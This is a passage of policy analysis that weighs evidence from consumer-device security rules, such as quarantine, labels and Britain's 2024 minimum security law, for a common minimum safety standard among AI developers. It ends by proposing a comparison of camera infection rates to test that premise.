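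Quarantine has the best experimental evidence of any remedy here, but it left the makers' incentives unchanged. No one has yet shown that labels affect real purchases. The argument for a common minimum in AI therefore rests more on the logic of the two-developer game than on results from the device market. The argument is fairly strong for known precautions that an inspector can check. It is much weaker for dangers that nobody knows how to remove, where liability or a slower pace would have to reduce more of the risk.

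Internet providers could supply the missing evidence about devices by comparing infection rates for similar cameras sold in Britain before and after April 2024, when its minimum security law took effect. They would also need rates for the same makers' cameras in a country without such a law. If infection rates fell for the British cameras but not for the others, the premise that minimum rules make devices more secure would be much stronger.
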